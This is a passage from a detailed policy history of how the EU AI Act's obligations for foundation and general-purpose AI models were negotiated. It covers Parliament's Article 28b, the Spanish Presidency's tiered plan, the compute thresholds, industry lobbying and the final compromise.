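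These duties applied whether the developer provided the model on its own, inside a product, as a service or as open source. But a recital made clear that Parliament was not treating every foundation model as high-risk.

Zenner supported the approach but criticised the resulting article. He wrote that it "lacks detail and clarity" and would depend heavily on standards, benchmarks and Commission guidelines that did not exist. He considered the duties on data and on generative AI too vague to deal with copyright and data protection problems. Developers would check most of their own work, and it was still undecided whether outsiders should audit the most capable models.

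Zenner's biggest complaint was that Article 28b put the same duties on every developer, large or small. By his account, GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and only a few companies could afford such models. Those companies could also afford compliance, so the article might entrench them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023 that new laws not hold back smaller companies, open-source models and small-scale research. Zenner proposed limiting the article to "systemic" foundation models, which the Commission would designate much as it designates very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. His possible criteria included the money and computation that went into a model.

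### One recruitment tool under five texts

Zenner also gives an example that helps in comparing the drafts. A European software company builds GPT-4 into a tool for handling job applications, and a city buys the tool to fill its vacancies. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the software company has to meet the full requirements for high-risk providers under every version, but OpenAI's obligations differ between versions.

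| Text | Duties of the model's developer |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No provision on general-purpose models |
| Slovenian draft, 29 November 2021, Article 52a | None merely for supplying the model; a recital encourages cooperation |
| French draft, 13 May 2022, Articles 4a–4c | A selection of the high-risk requirements, unless the developer has excluded high-risk uses in good faith or is a small or medium-sized company |
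| General approach, 6 December 2022, Articles 4a–4c | The high-risk requirements as the Commission adapts them, from the date its implementing acts apply; the exemption for excluded uses remains |
| Parliament's mandate, 14 June 2023, Article 28b | Seven duties before release, whatever the use, and three more for generative AI |

Suppose the model rates applicants lower when they write in a language rare in its training data. Under the first two texts, only the software company is responsible for this fault. Under the French draft, OpenAI has to examine its data with high-risk uses in mind, unless it has validly excluded them. Under Parliament's mandate, OpenAI has to look for the bias before it releases the model, and it cannot avoid that duty with a disclaimer.

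Parliament also proposed duties for the rest of the chain. The software company and its suppliers would have to agree in writing on what information the suppliers must provide. The city would have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the decision.

Some people might use the model to mass-produce false news stories, even if nobody uses it for anything on the high-risk list. Article 4b of the general approach does little about this harm because it covers a developer's product only as a potential high-risk system. Article 28b requires the developer to identify and reduce a range of risks, including risks to democracy.

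The main difference between the Council's and Parliament's texts was what triggered their rules. The Council's rules applied when a high-risk use was possible, while Parliament's applied once a model with general abilities existed, even if no one had yet put it to use. The common summary that the Council regulated systems and Parliament regulated models is only roughly right, because the Council's articles also covered developers that sold only a pre-trained model.

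Both sets of articles were added before the trilogues, but the Council's had received much more scrutiny. They had gone through three Presidencies, and companies and a foreign government had objected to them in detail. Parliament's Article 28b was at most a few months old when the first trilogue began on the day of the plenary vote.

The Council's and Parliament's mandates each added an Article 4b, but the two provisions are unrelated. The Council's covers general-purpose systems, while Parliament's creates a duty of AI literacy. The Council's Article 4b corresponds to Parliament's Article 28b, and the Spanish Presidency paired the two when it presented its compromise on general-purpose systems to the Council of the EU in late 2023.

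## June to November 2023: tiered rules for powerful models, and the opposition of France, Germany and Italy

The Council and Parliament did not reconcile their respective Articles 4b and 28b over the summer of 2023. The second trilogue, in July, dealt mostly with less controversial parts of the Act. The third, on 2 and 3 October, ended without agreement on which systems count as high-risk. The Spanish Presidency then set out the plan that shaped the rest of the talks on general-purpose AI in a note of 17 October to the ambassadors in Coreper, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

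### The note of 17 October

The note has no draft articles on this subject, but an annex describes "landing zones", outcomes that both sides might accept. Negotiators would reach a common understanding at the fourth trilogue on 24 October. Technical staff would then write the provisions, and the Presidency would ask Coreper for a revised mandate before the trilogue of 6 December. For the moment, the Presidency wanted only "early feedback" from the ambassadors.

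The annex defines a foundation model as one that can "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". This definition drops Parliament's wording about training on broad data at scale and leaves the method for measuring competence to implementing acts. The annex then sets out three groups of duties. Several of the duties involve red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

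| Group | What puts a developer in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Meeting the definition | Before release: document the model and its training, including the results of internal red-teaming, and evaluate the model by standard protocols. After release: inform the companies that build on it and let them test it |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Training compute above a threshold, or a decision by the AI Office | In addition, before release: regular red-teaming by outside testers whom the Office has vetted, and a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones. After release: regular compliance checks by independent auditors or researchers |
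| General-purpose systems used at scale | [10 000] registered business users or [45 million] registered end users | Red-teaming by vetted outside testers, and a system for assessing and reducing risks |

The annex omits much of Article 28b. Parliament wanted every developer to identify and reduce risks, but the annex applies this duty only to the second and third groups. It includes no duties on energy use or quality management. Auditors would check only whether a developer had met its transparency duties, not whether its model was safe.

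A model whose training run passed the threshold would be presumed to belong in the "very capable" group. Its developer would then have to notify the AI Office, and could argue in the same notification that the model didn't belong there. In exceptional cases the Office could also add a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from scientists.

The note gives no figure for the threshold but ties it to the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025, and acknowledges that the method rests on very recent research into language models alone. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis published after the deal, reports that the thresholds debated in the trilogues ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Depending on the number chosen, the group could have included a great many models or almost none. FLOP here means the total number of operations in a training run, roughly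 the speed of the hardware multiplied by the time it runs. A cluster that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second (say, 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ each) reaches 10²¹ in under two minutes and 10²⁶ in about 116 days.

The user thresholds for the third group were in square brackets because they were still undecided. Both match the figures in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. A provider above them could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks that come with wide use. One option in the annex was to extend the duties to smaller systems that proved risky.

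In the recruitment example from the previous section, OpenAI would have had to document GPT-4, evaluate it and let the software company test it. Whether OpenAI also had to look for bias as part of a risk system depended on a numerical threshold that nobody had set. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so it might have fallen below a threshold set for the models of 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT could still have fallen into the third group because it had a very large number of users.

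The Council's older approach remained alongside the new groups. Every provider of a general-purpose system would have to state whether customers could use it for high-risk purposes. Those who said no would have to detect and prevent such use, and those who said yes would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each use they allowed. Developers of foundation models would also have to show that they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from training, and publish a summary of their training content using a template from the AI Office. Providers of generative systems would have to make their output detectable as artificial.

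The annex puts all enforcement for foundation models and large-scale systems at EU level. The AI Office could demand documents, organise compliance checks, investigate after an alert and order corrections. As a last resort, it could suspend a model. The Commission would host the office, and levies on the developers in the upper groups could pay for its extra staff.

### How much came from the Commission

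The note went out under the Presidency's name and describes the landing zones as "prepared at technical level", which could refer to staff from any of the three institutions.

The best evidence of the Commission's role dates from two weeks earlier. On 3 October, Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relayed a report by the French outlet Contexte that had appeared in another organisation's newsletter. According to Contexte, the Commission had orally suggested a two-tier solution at the third trilogue. All foundation models would follow practices such as documentation and testing, and models and systems with a significant impact would face further duties, such as evaluation or outside audits. Commission sources said that the threshold wasn't clear yet, that size could be a criterion, and that they expected to present the idea to the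 member states on 6 October. The account is third-hand, but it is specific, and most of it reappears in the note.

The annex also suggests a Commission origin. It argues at some length for placing the AI Office in the Commission, and it models the vetted testers on a scheme in the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models at Stanford University, likewise attributed a two-tier approach to the Commission and described the Presidency as pushing for one. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* presents the graduated system as the Commission's response to the paper that France and Germany wrote in November. The system can't have originated then, because the tiers were already in the October note, but this account may fit a later Commission draft.

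The Commission therefore very probably brought the two tiers into the negotiations. It may not have invented them, because Open Future had suggested something similar in July and Zenner had proposed special duties for "systemic" models. It is unclear who added the third group or drafted the annex, but the record shows that the compute and user thresholds were added during the trilogue.

### Objections to the thresholds

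In October, Google sent the member states a paper opposing the plan, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Its main argument was that compute does not measure risk. The threshold would treat two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one of the developers had cleaned its data and tested the result. Better algorithms also get more performance out of less compute, so an unsafe model could fall below the threshold. Google thought user numbers were no better a measure, because a developer learns them only after release, and a system with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in critical sectors. It wanted regulators to test what models do, much as they crash-test cars.

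The point about small models is a good one, and the note only partly addresses it by letting the AI Office designate a model below the threshold. But Google's alternative had a bigger weakness. Google acknowledged that the benchmarks it wanted were not yet established and proposed developing them through a code of practice, so there might have been no way to decide which models the Act covered when it began to apply.

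Google also opposed mandatory outside testing, citing the lack of settled standards, the shortage of qualified testers and the danger that one tester would see the secrets of several competitors. It said developers should disclose their red-teaming methods but keep the results private. It asked the negotiators to reject the group for systems used at scale and warned against "hasty and substantive changes" without proper assessment. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but the note contained no estimate of what the duties would cost or how many companies they would cover.

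European companies were less hostile to tiered rules than the opposition of France, Germany and Italy in November might suggest. On 24 October the European AI Forum, an association of the continent's AI sector, issued a statement with the German start-up Aleph Alpha and two other companies. In the statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the signatories say they do not oppose tiers but reject the compute threshold, partly because they misread FLOP as a measure of speed rather than of total computation. They proposed dividing models by openness instead. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had only the duties that applied to all models. A developer that kept its model closed would have faced testing by vetted outside testers, a risk system that covered systemic risks, and independent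 audits.

That is nearly all of the note's second group. The proposal would have mainly affected American companies, whose most advanced models were closed at the time, so Aleph Alpha had an interest in it. Still, the company had endorsed binding duties for some foundation models two and a half weeks before the talks broke down.

### From the October trilogue to the walkout

On 24 October the negotiators agreed on wording for Article 6, which decides when a system is high-risk (Morgan Lewis, *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining*, 2023). For powerful foundation models, they agreed only on general guidance (International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages*, 2023). Kohn and van Neerven write in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023) that Parliament had given up its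 plan for uniform rules and that a tiered approach now seemed within reach.

The Presidency circulated a draft on 5 November that renamed the top group "high-impact" models. All developers would have to supply technical documentation and proof that they complied with copyright law. Developers of high-impact models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess systemic risks and submit to audits. A draft on supervision followed two days later. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), it would have given the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties, on its own initiative or on a complaint, and to require access to the model.

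The Council and Parliament disagreed over who should define "high-impact". The Council wanted the Commission to do it in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself, so that it would have a say in them. Bitkom had made much the same objection to the Council's implementing acts a year earlier.

The talks then broke down. By Kohn and van Neerven's account, governments opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. This account probably combines two meetings, because Parliament doesn't sit in Council working parties. Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) places the walkout at a technical trilogue on 10 November and attributes it to the Presidency's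 lack of a clear mandate.

In its October note, the Presidency had asked the ambassadors for their views on the tiers but put off its request for a mandate until December. It had also assured them that it had addressed all the concerns delegations raised between 4 and 12 October. So when several governments came out against the tiers, it had no Council decision to cite. Negotiating in principle before seeking a mandate had saved time in October, but it meant that in November Parliament was bargaining with a Presidency that could not commit the Council.

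Kai Zenner told IAPP that when he left the room on 10 November he would have put the chance of passing the Act at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the middle of the following week he was back to even odds of it passing before the June 2024 European elections. Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, called 6 December "the last date". His fellow rapporteur, Benifei, suggested saving time on the governance rules by leaving some details out of the text for the AI Office to work out afterwards.

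### The joint paper

About a week after the walkout, France, Germany and Italy set out their position in a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act regulates uses of AI rather than the technology because the risk lies in the use. Rules for general-purpose *systems* fit that approach, since a system can go into a specific application, but rules for the underlying *models* do not, and they opposed writing "un-tested norms" for models into the Act. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, drawing on the principles that the G7 countries had developed that year.

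The mandatory part was a model card for every foundation model, which would describe what the model does, how it works and its limits. The card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could set up a sanction system after an impact assessment. The governments also rejected a two-tier approach, without explaining why.

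Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* calls their opposition a U-turn. The term fits the change since October, when agreement had seemed close, but fits less well when their position is compared with the general approach of December 2022, which all three governments had supported and which also focused on high-risk uses.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral, made the same case on 16 November in a statement that Willison (2023), a software developer, reproduces: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He compared language models to the programming language C, noting that lawmakers ban malware written in C but not the language itself.

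The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued, as Zenner had, that some risks come from the model itself. The comparison with C is weak on this point, because a language model can rate job applicants lower as a result of the text it was trained on, which a programming language can't do. In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis wrote that the proposal amounted to lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions, and that it moved the costs of compliance and liability onto thousands of smaller companies and public bodies. He slightly overstates the first criticism, since the governance body could have checked model cards and sanctions were possible later, though only after an observation period of unstated length, an analysis, an impact assessment and presumably a new law.

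The third reply concerned the Act's structure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* disputes the claim that model rules abandon the risk-based approach. Systemic risks are by nature not tied to a single use, so covering them adds a category of risk without dropping that approach. The 2021 proposal also already expected suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that used them, though only in a recital. The paper's reading seems better, but the three governments had a point that the norms were untested. Nobody knew yet what a systemic risk assessment of a language model would consist of, and the October note acknowledged that the tools for it were still evolving.

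Researchers also publicly defended binding rules. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), an opinion piece published in Le Monde on 27 November, argued that the Act had to cover the most capable models. The next day, AI experts warned the German government in a letter, which Bareis quotes, that a weakened or failed Act would count as "a historic failure". Scholars, think tanks and civil society organisations backed the Spanish approach in another letter. But Sarah Chander of the civil society group European Digital Rights had criticised Parliament's rules on foundation models as too limited.

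To pass the Council, a law needs the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have close to half the population, but a blocking minority needs at least four governments, so they needed one ally. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* had already reported opposition from "several Member States", including France and Germany. By 21 November, Table.Media's *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) described it as foreseeable that binding rules for foundation models would not get a qualified majority.

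### What the lobbying record shows

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, collected most of the available evidence. Its *Byte by byte* (November 2023) draws on public registers of meetings and on documents the group obtained from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. The group is openly hostile to the companies it studies, so its findings need to be separated from its conclusions.

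The meeting counts are a solid measure of access, but they can't show what anyone achieved with it. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held in 2023 by the time of the count, 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, and about two thirds of them (185) were with industry, compared with 56% between 2019 and 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put industry's share of the high-level Commission meetings in 2023 at 78%, below the 87% that the earlier count implies.

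Microsoft's recommendations of 11 September, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), called the provisions on foundation models especially important. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft supported Parliament's more targeted approach but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and exempt models not placed on the market. Microsoft, Google and Meta all objected to the disclosure of copyrighted training material. Meta sent the member states a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' four-column document, with "Meta's suggestion" where the draft agreement would normally go. In August, the US government had also suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

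Some of the group's inferences are weaker. It concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks because a paper of 13 October urged lawmakers to focus on the most capable models, four days before the press reported the tiers. But Open Future had already published the outline of the two-tier idea on 3 October. A leak is still quite possible, since the Presidency had discussed the landing zones with 27 delegations by 12 October, but the paper's date doesn't prove one. The group also reports that Google wanted the tier for advanced models rejected. In its October paper, however, Google rejects the tier for systems used at scale and asks for a code of practice for the most advanced models.

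There is circumstantial evidence that Mistral and Aleph Alpha changed their governments' policy, and Corporate Europe Observatory says in its 2024 piece that their lobbying was decisive. Cédric O, a former French minister for the digital economy, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral. He wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter against them from 150 European companies. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and the French government hoped it would produce a European rival to ChatGPT. An anonymous source told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany was moving towards the French position.

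None of this shows what the companies asked ministers for in the autumn. In its October statement, Aleph Alpha accepted more regulation than the three governments did in their joint paper. In TechCrunch's *France’s Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*, Mistral denied that it had lobbied to block AI regulation, and said it supported safety rules for applications but thought the draft had become too bureaucratic. The governments also had their own reasons. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, told officials and industry representatives from the three countries that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. That belief would explain the joint paper even without lobbying, although the companies presumably encouraged it.

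MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act. This came to light later and complicates the story of European champions resisting American giants, but the overlap doesn't show that the two companies coordinated their lobbying.

### The Commission's text of 19 November

The Commission circulated a compromise text on the day that Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) carried Reuters' report of the three governments' agreement. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All developers of such models would document them in model cards, as France, Germany and Italy had proposed. Models that posed a systemic risk, initially identified by their training compute, would carry extra duties, which kept the tiers that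 the three governments had rejected. Codes of practice would show developers how to comply, but the text did not mention sanctions.

Almost all the parties in or close to the negotiations supported some kind of code of practice, but they disagreed about whether binding duties should back it. Google asked for a code in October, after the Presidency's note had already proposed a voluntary one for risk assessment. The joint paper also called for codes.

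Parliament rejected the joint paper, and its shadow rapporteurs called off a meeting on Monday 20 November. The next day Parliament's negotiators met the Council and the Commission to discuss the Commission's text, which became the new basis for the talks. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, another technical meeting on 27 November, nine days before the final trilogue, ended without progress on foundation models.

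## 28 November 2023 to July 2024: the compromise text, the December deal and the final wording

On 28 November 2023, eight days before the final trilogue, the Spanish Presidency sent the ambassadors a complete draft chapter on general-purpose models and wanted a decision that week. The draft was in another of the Council of the European Union's notes titled *Preparation for the trilogue*. It became Articles 51 to 56 of the Act after negotiators changed the threshold, the evaluation duty, the treatment of open source and much else. They made nearly all of these changes in nine days.

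### What the ambassadors approved

The Presidency presented the draft as a merger of the Council's Article 4b and Parliament's Article 28b, with "only very limited obligations". All developers would evaluate their models using standard protocols, document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and mark synthetic output so that machines could detect it. Developers of models with systemic risk would also help the Commission write codes of practice, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware.

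A model could enter the upper group through its capabilities, its reach or a decision by the AI Office. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would be presumed to have high capabilities, and one with 10,000 registered business users in the EU would be presumed to have the required reach.

Since its October note, the Presidency had given up the vetted outside testers, the regular checks by independent auditors and the separate group for systems used at scale. It kept that group's figure for business users but applied it to models. France, Germany and Italy still didn't get what they had asked for in their joint paper, because the tiers remained.

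Parts of the draft were unfinished. The articles had letters instead of numbers, the definition of a downstream provider (a company that builds a system on someone else's model) was a placeholder, and the maximum fine was written as "[X]%" of turnover. The Presidency also asked the ambassadors whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, and whether codes of practice could cover the measurement of energy use.

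Shortly before the ambassadors met on 1 December, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The ambassadors nevertheless approved the revised mandate that day, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reports. It is unclear whether the three governments had changed their position or lacked a fourth government to help block the mandate. Either way, the Presidency now had a Council decision to cite, which it had lacked at the walkout of 10 November.

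### Three texts compared

The table compares the Council of the European Union's October note and November draft with the published Act. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains the wording of the final classification rules and definitions.

| Subject | Note of 17 October 2023 | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Published Act, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the upper group | No figure; the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (Article 51) |
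| Business users | [10 000] put a *system* in a group of its own | 10 000 put a *model* in the upper group, by presumption | 10 000 count as one criterion when the Commission designates a model (Annex XIII) |
| Who must evaluate models | All developers | All developers | Developers of models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
| External testing | Regular red-teaming by vetted outsiders for the upper groups | No duty; developers document any internal or external adversarial testing | Adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, with no duty to use outsiders (Article 55) |
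| Marking of synthetic output | Providers of AI systems | Providers of models | Providers of AI systems (Article 50) |
| Role of codes | Voluntary code on risk for the upper group | A way for all developers to show compliance; an approved code creates a presumption of conformity | A way to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists (Articles 53, 55 and 56) |
| Open source | No exemption | No exemption in the draft; the ambassadors are asked about one | Exemption from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright duties, and not for models with systemic risk (Article 53) |
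| How the threshold changes | By reference to measuring methods set in implementing acts | Implementing acts | Delegated acts (Article 51) |
| Research before release | No exclusion | Excludes research, development and prototyping *activities* before release | Excludes *models* used for those activities before they are placed on the market (Article 3) |
| General-purpose systems with high-risk uses | Their providers meet the high-risk requirements, possibly adapted | The same, with the adapted requirements due in [18 months] | No adapted requirements; whoever gives the system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider (Article 25) |

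Smaller developers no longer had to evaluate their models, but developers of the most capable models had to do more than in November. Adversarial testing became compulsory for them, replacing the odd duty to help draw up codes. Some of the older wording survived in Article 53, which still requires every developer to document the "results of its evaluation", although most developers have no duty to carry one out.

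The duty to mark AI-generated content moved from systems to models and back. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, explains that the published text places the duty in Article 50, outside the chapter on models, and applies it to systems that generate audio, images, video or text. A company that releases only a model therefore has no marking duty until someone, possibly the same company, turns it into a system.

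The last row of the table shows the end of the approach the Council had worked on since 2022. The draft of 28 November still provided for implementing acts on general-purpose systems, but the Act does not. Article 25 instead makes a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose responsible for that system. The original supplier must cooperate with that company, unless the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This is fairly close to the Slovenian draft of 2021, with a duty to cooperate added. The Council could accept this change because the new chapter on models covered the developers that Article 4b was meant to reach.

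The annexes changed too. In November the Presidency wanted every developer to describe its evaluation strategy, any adversarial testing and the architecture of the system in detail. Annex XI of the Act requires these only from developers of models with systemic risk. It also adds two items that were not in the November list and apply to all developers: the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and any methods used to detect biases in the training data. Annex XII lists the shorter set of information for companies that build on a model.

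The effect of the research exclusion depends on whether it covers activities or models. If it covers activities before release, a developer can experiment freely but might still have to show, once it releases the model, that it managed the risks of building it. If it covers models used for research before release, a company could argue that a powerful model it keeps in-house for research isn't a general-purpose model under the Act. The drafters also widened the duty to assess systemic risks, which in the November version covered risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it. Article 55 adds risks from the model's development. The two changes are consistent if the duty begins when a company decides to market a model and then also covers how it built the model. Together they leave little that applies to a model the company never releases.

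### Where 10²⁵ came from

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a January 2024 paper by Cornelia Kutterer, traces the idea of regulating models by compute to AI governance researchers. A widely read July 2023 paper on frontier models had offered 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a simple test for dangerous capabilities. The US executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 then set 10²⁶ as the threshold above which developers had to report to the government. The Presidency's figure of 28 November was therefore already in circulation.

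The final threshold of 10²⁵ had no comparable source. The Belgian Presidency, which took over in January 2024, described it in the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) as "higher than what the EP initially wanted" but lower than the Council's 10²⁶. The Presidency gave no technical reason, so the figure looks like a compromise. Kutterer asks how this lower number relates to the "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" that the July paper had tied to 10²⁶, and none of the negotiating documents explains this.

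The tenfold cut has a large practical effect. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Together, the 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

- To reach 10²⁵ they need 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
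- To reach 10²⁶ they need 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

Ten months is unusually long for a training run. To reach 10²⁶ in a month, which is a normal length, the developer would need about 100,000 such chips. The November threshold was therefore out of reach for nearly everyone in 2023, which was consistent with the October plan to catch the best models of 2024 and 2025. The December threshold covered models that people were already using.

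Few such models existed. OpenAI and Google did not publish their figures, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both lie between the two thresholds. Google announced Gemini on 6 December, the day the final trilogue opened. Two weeks earlier, the American start-up Inflection had reported about 10²⁵ FLOP for its Inflection-2 model, almost exactly the lower threshold.

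The December deal put GPT-4 in the upper group, but the November draft would probably have done so too. OpenAI very likely had more than 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which was enough by itself under that draft. The two changes had a bigger effect on popular models of modest size. Under the November draft, such a model would have been presumed to carry systemic risk once it had enough business customers. Under the Act, its developer has no extra duties unless the Commission designates the model individually. For a European start-up that hoped to win many customers with small, efficient models, this probably mattered more than a higher compute threshold.

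### Who gave way in December

The final trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December, after about 36 hours of negotiation according to Gstrein and colleagues. The Council announced the deal on 9 December. The part on models seems to have been ready before the rest. On 7 December the Presidency distributed a compromise, which the French outlet Contexte leaked and Kutterer worked from. It already contained the threshold of 10²⁵, the narrower evaluation duty, the exemption for open source and the replacement of codes by standards.

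Parliament gave up the most. Its Article 28b had required every foundation model developer to manage risks, but the Act requires this only of developers in the upper group, while the others mainly provide documents. Parliament also failed to restore compulsory external testing. In return, it got binding duties in the law itself, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed, along with a lower threshold and compulsory adversarial testing.

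The Council gave way on the threshold and on part of the control over it. The choice was between implementing acts, on which national experts vote, and delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can veto after the Commission has adopted them. On 28 November the Presidency told the ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts, but asked them which of six disputed cases they could concede. According to the Belgian Presidency, the Council conceded two, the updating of the compute threshold and of the criteria for classifying models, on the ground that only delegated acts were legally possible there. This gave Parliament a say over which models would be in the upper group, which it had sought since the disagreement over "high-impact" models in early November.

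The two sides kept the Council's preference for flexible rules on codes of practice but added a backstop. Article 56 required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, and if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules through an implementing act. The negotiators also lowered the legal value of a code. Under the November text, a developer that followed an approved code would have been presumed to meet the law. Under the Act, that presumption comes from complying with a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a code helps a developer demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. Kutterer could not see why the legislators wanted both, since companies and civil society groups would put effort into codes that standards would then displace, and standards are slower to write and may suit fast-changing models less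 well.

Developers also received more time. By the Belgian Presidency's account, the rules on models would apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, fines could not be imposed for another year, and models already on the market would have until two years after the rules took effect to comply. GPT-4 therefore had until August 2027. The maximum fine, which the Spanish Presidency had left blank in November, was set at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for providers of high-risk systems.

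The Council's announcement of the agreement still used the term "foundation models", which the draft had already dropped, and described the high-impact ones as performing "well above the average". The legal test is stricter, requiring capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

### From the deal to the Official Journal

Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) reports that the governments did not receive a consolidated text until 21 January, three days before their experts met to discuss it. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online* (2024) reports that it leaked the next day, first as an 892-page table of the competing versions and then as a 258-page consolidated text. The Belgian Presidency circulated the official version on 26 January, and the ambassadors voted on 2 February. Leino-Sandberg's interviewees described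 a similar pattern, in which delegations got long documents days before a meeting. The late delivery probably did limited harm to the chapter on models, because a draft had been available since 7 December and the Presidency described the work of January as bringing the recitals into line with the agreed articles.

France objected that the threshold for models was too low and the public summary of training content too broad, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024). Some governments discussed reopening the trilogue. The liberal FDP, a party in the German government, had been arguing for lighter requirements but dropped its objections. On 30 January the digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support what he called "an acceptable compromise", as Agence Europe reported. France followed, and the vote on 2 February was unanimous.

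Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France obtained regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital on copyright. A source told the agency that there had been few last-minute changes to the text. The Presidency's note of 26 January supports this, since it already describes the Commission as "obliged" to adapt the threshold and cites a recital on protecting trade secrets. The published article of the Act is looser than the French account suggests. The Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, but only "when necessary", and no interval is set. The French economy ministry said that France had "been heard", which may have mattered more than the wording.

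The Commission adopted its decision to set up the AI Office on 24 January, nine days before the ambassadors approved the law that the office would enforce.

The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) reports that the EU's legal experts had not yet validated the version members voted on. CECE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the European construction equipment industry, refers to "major errors" in that version and attributes the unfinished revision to the extensive changes made in the trilogues. Parliament published the corrections in mid-April. DataGuidance's *Parliament publishes corrigendum on its position on AI Act* (2024) describes them as changes to language, numbering and references. No member objected to them at the plenary on 24 April, so they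 took effect without a vote.

At least one correction seems to have changed the meaning. On 12 April, four days before the corrigendum, the International Bar Association published an analysis by the lawyer Innocenzo Genna that quotes the definition of systemic risk from what was then the latest official text. In that text, as in the compromise of 7 December, the risk must have a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach "*and* with actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. In the published Act, the significant impact can be due to reach "*or* due to" such effects. The change very probably came with the corrigendum.

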